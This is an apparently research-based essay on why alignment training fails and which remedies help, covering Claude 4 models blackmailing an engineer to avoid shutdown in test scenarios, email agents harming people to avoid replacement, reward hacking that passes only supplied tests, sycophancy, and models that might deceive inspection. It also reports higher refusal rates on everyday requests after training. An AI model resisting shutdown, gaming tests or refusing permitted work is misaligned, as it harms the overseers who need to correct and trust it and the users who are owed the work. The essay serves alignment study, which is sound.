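The training also made the model more cautious. It refused 2.7% of everyday requests and 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, while the comparison model refused 1.5% and 13.2%. Refusals don't explain the whole gain, since the model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions both models had answered. It gained an average of 3.6 points on 16 evaluations built from real user data, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognize artificial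 tests, though the researchers don't rule this out.

Azarbal and colleagues had less success with adding cases. They trained the model Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice, which represented any behaviour that is wanted in one context but not elsewhere, and tried to keep it well behaved on every other subject. Mixing about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers into the training data slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving those examples more weight improved alignment but made the model worse at the medical task it was supposed to learn.

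A better method was to use the examples to hold the model near its starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_\theta$ the one in training, the total loss has the form

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{align}}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta,\pi_0\mid x)\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' next-word probabilities differ on an alignment example $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that difference. Of the seven methods compared, this one and a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers gave the best trade-offs in the medical experiment, but neither eliminated the trade-off. The same 300 examples could therefore help or slightly harm, depending on how training used them.

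It also matters which cases engineers add. To stop the maths model from confirming wrong answers about greatest common divisors, the corrections had to be about greatest common divisors. In a toy experiment that showed the same pattern, researchers taught a model to assign colours to points based on an accompanying word, then reversed the rule for words naming positive emotions. The model's accuracy with every other category of word fell to zero. Adding one word from another category usually restored the old rule for that word but not for others like it. With five words from a category, the improvement began to spread to further categories.

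### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Cases that closely resemble a failure may not be the best ones to add. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They considered three explanations:

- Training for good behaviour had rewarded this by mistake.
- Training for other skills had generalized badly.
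- Safety training had a gap, so the models fell back on what they had learned about AI characters from the text used in pretraining.

They now think the third explanation is largely responsible. Almost all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Further reinforcement learning made the models better behaved, which counts against the first two explanations. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

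To fill the gap, the researchers generated about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant declined to do anything unethical. Training on these reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated responses with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant declined in these examples too, but was more likely to explain its values. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

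In a third set of examples, the *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of a word) matched the result of a set of dilemmas 28 times as large and did better on a broader assessment. Most of this benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

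The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to ordinary harmful requests. The requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use in answering them, but the model improved somewhat faster on the blackmail scenarios and similar tests.

Diagnosing a gap was useful because it meant there was no need to look for a faulty reward. But the diagnosis did not show that advice to a user would fill the gap better than thousands of near-copies of the test. Under the stricter standard from Shah's pull-request quiz, feedback is good only if it rewards good behaviour done for the right reasons. The first set of dilemmas arguably gave poor feedback by that standard.

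### Explaining the demonstrations beforehand

Engineers can also leave the demonstrations unchanged and alter what the model learns before it trains on them. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining on general text and fine-tuning on examples of desired behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this stage to train models on documents that discuss a "model spec", a written account of how the model should behave and why.

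The training examples in their simplest experiment expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, that could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things or just a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American values, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese examples. The copy trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the copy trained on the American values spec took more pro-American positions on political questions.

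The weighing of explanations by Bayes' rule, as with the harmless facts about Hitler, shows how this could work. If $D$ is the cheese data, then

$$\frac{P(\text{affordable}\mid D,\text{documents})}{P(\text{American}\mid D,\text{documents})}=\frac{P(\text{affordable}\mid \text{documents})}{P(\text{American}\mid \text{documents})}\times\frac{P(D\mid\text{affordable})}{P(D\mid\text{American})}$$

If both values predict the cheese preferences equally well, the last factor is 1, so the documents determine which one is favored. But the models generalized less well with the documents alone, so the cheese examples still mattered. Perhaps the examples made the models more likely to have either value at all.

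The researchers then turned to a more serious problem. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by causing harm. The spec discussed self-preservation and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations without tools. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
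|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining on the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without midtraining. Both versions were close to zero misalignment at that point, so a harder test might still show a difference between them.

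OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a test of three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about AIs that choose the aligned action in fictional scenarios. Another trained on as many documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same training in reasoning, maths and coding, without any safety training.

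On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the versions trained on good and bad examples usually scored about the same, and at least as well as the version without documents. In one evaluation, the bad examples led to better behaviour than the good ones. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may simply have made alignment more prominent to the model.

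The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues followed their documents with demonstrations of the same principles, and neither stage alone came close to the combined result. OpenAI deliberately left such demonstrations out. Document quantity is probably not the main difference, since Li and colleagues used only 41 million tokens.

However, Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, without adding demonstrations aimed at the problem. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which in their case rewarded harmless behaviour. Their documents also explained an AI's character and reasons at length. Either the rewards or the explanations could account for the better result, and the experiments do not separate the two.

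### Is a document a specification?

A model spec is a specification in the everyday sense, and its details matter. Li and colleagues compared a spec containing only rules with two longer versions of equal length, one that also explained the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misalignment. Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations.

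But the documents affect fine-tuning by changing the parameters it starts from. They do not demonstrate the behaviour the model learns in fine-tuning, and nobody scores the model's actions against them during midtraining. In the notation $g=F(R,\Lambda^{\text{Train}},b,z)$, the documents belong to $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ if we count all the text the model trained on, and to the learner's bias $b$ if we start counting at fine-tuning. The cheese experiment changed the values the model learned while holding the fine-tuning data fixed, and a change of inductive bias would have the same effect.

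One practical way to approach the question is to reverse what the documents recommend and see whether the model's behaviour reverses too. The behaviour changed to match in the cheese experiment but mostly didn't in OpenAI's conversation tests, so a document written as a specification may not work as one.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model trained on the constitution answered differently when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about its own. It had learned what the document says about Claude without fully adopting those views.

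An engineer doesn't need to decide whether midtraining documents are a specification or a source of bias before trying them, but both descriptions suggest useful checks. The first is a reason to look for missing explanations and ambiguous rules, and the second is a reason to test whether the documents' effect survives later training. The documents also need to be assigned to a team within the division of responsibilities that Chris Leong proposed in *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, or each team may assume that another has checked them.

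### Keeping several goals in play

All these methods are meant to make a model learn the right goal. Shah and colleagues also discuss keeping several models that fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. Inverse reward design similarly uses several candidate rewards, but the robot plans for the worst of them instead of asking.

Such a group, or ensemble, helps only if its members generalize differently. Suppose each of $K$ agents independently learns the proxy goal with probability $p$. The chance that all of them learn it, leaving nobody to object, is

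$$p^K$$

With ten agents, this is about 0.1% when $p=0.5$ and about 90% when $p=0.99$. An ensemble might therefore work in the coloured mazes, where agents trained with different seeds often preferred different objects. In CoinRun, where the proxy appeared consistently across seeds, all the agents would probably run past the coin.

Adding agents makes an objection more likely but also increases false alarms. If each of 20 agents independently objects to 2% of perfectly good actions, at least one objects to

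$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 33\%$$

of them. Shah and colleagues warn that requiring unanimity can make a system too conservative. Weighting the models by how plausible they are avoids this, but the result may then depend heavily on the prior. For large models, the cost of training and running many copies is a further obstacle.

Shah and colleagues also suggest selecting models by their internal computation, since feedback on outputs alone cannot separate the intended model from the deceptive one. If researchers could recognize deception inside a network, they could reject or penalize models that show it, which would give feedback on reasons as well as actions. But training might then produce a model that deceives the inspection method too. Other models could also help evaluate the first one, for example in a debate where each side earns reward for exposing flaws in the other's case. Shah and colleagues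 offered all of these as research directions, not as tested solutions.

### Changing the instructions

Inoculation prompting fits none of the four options neatly. Wichers and colleagues start with training examples that contain unwanted behaviour, such as programs that work only on the tests supplied. They keep the programs but change the prompts to ask for programs that work only on those tests. After training, the model is less likely to cheat when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

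A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose a model cheats with probability $p$ in response to a prompt, and its score for cheating, before conversion to a probability, is $h$. Training on an example of cheating pushes the score up in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h}=1-p$$

If the model would cheat 10% of the time after an ordinary prompt, the push is 0.9. If the new prompt raises this rate to 90%, the push falls to 0.1, so training has less to change. This agrees with Wichers and colleagues' finding that prompts inoculate better if they elicit the behaviour more strongly before training.

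A related method, recontextualization, also works when the model generates its own training answers. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes generating answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training on them as if the prompts had permitted it. This reduced four kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy and writing code to pass incorrect tests, without changing the labels or rewards. Recontextualization reverses the procedure in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, where removing the encouragement to cheat from the prompts before training led to more cheating than keeping it.

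If the specification is just the labels and rewards, recontextualization leaves it alone and the title is accurate. If it includes the training situations, recontextualization changes it, because prompts are part of those situations. A program that passes only the supplied tests is cheating after one prompt and doing as asked after another, so we cannot tell whether the feedback on it is wrong without looking at the situation. This gives some support to the starting point of the reduction claim.

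This is also a reason not to use the label to choose a remedy. The training signal in these cases is misspecified in the ordinary sense, but the remedy leaves the signal in place and changes what the model learns from it.

The protection can be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested it by training GPT-4.1, with eight random seeds, on insecure code preceded by the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained models were still misaligned under several other instructions, including a benign one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* describes the same risk when someone restores the training phrase or a close paraphrase. It proposes adding a further training stage that teaches the model to give its ordinary answers even when the phrase is present.

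### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

The remedies that helped do not line up well with the faults:

| Failure | Fault in training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Missing cases | Moving some coins |
| Maths model confirms wrong answers | Missing cases | Corrections on the same subject |
| Claude 4 models resort to blackmail | Probably a gap in safety training | Answers that explain their reasons, documents and stories |
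| Model learns to cheat from examples of cheating | Wrong examples | Prompts that ask for cheating |

"Specification failure" in the broad sense covers all four rows, so it cannot help anyone choose among the remedies in the last column. The narrower diagnoses are more helpful, but mainly for ruling remedies out.

Engineers who blame the reward when the real problem is missing cases may spend a lot of money on better graders and get nearly the same model, because the old feedback was already correct on every case that occurred. If they then patch the failure by training on near-copies of the test that revealed it, they may also lose their best way of detecting the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test and then almost never resorted to blackmail in it. But Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than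 Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include those dilemmas. Tests of other situations also keep revealing new problems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

The opposite mistake is to blame missing cases or the learner when the feedback is wrong. Adding cases scored with the same faulty feedback then strengthens the unwanted behaviour, as would happen if the CoinRun designers moved the coins but kept rewarding with $R_B$. Kutasov and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they used their existing preference model, which predicts human judgments, to choose training responses to the dilemmas. The result was worse than with a simple check that the assistant had declined. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated for such situations. They also do not expect explanatory documents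 to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

This second mistake seems worse, because the error grows with the effort put into the remedy. It is also often easier to prevent. Rescoring a sample of existing cases requires no new training runs, whereas testing whether new cases or a different learner would help requires several. But when nobody can judge the feedback reliably, even a small sample may be hard to check. In that case, inoculation prompting is worth trying before the diagnosis is complete, since it requires only a guess about the unwanted behaviour, not a corrected reward.
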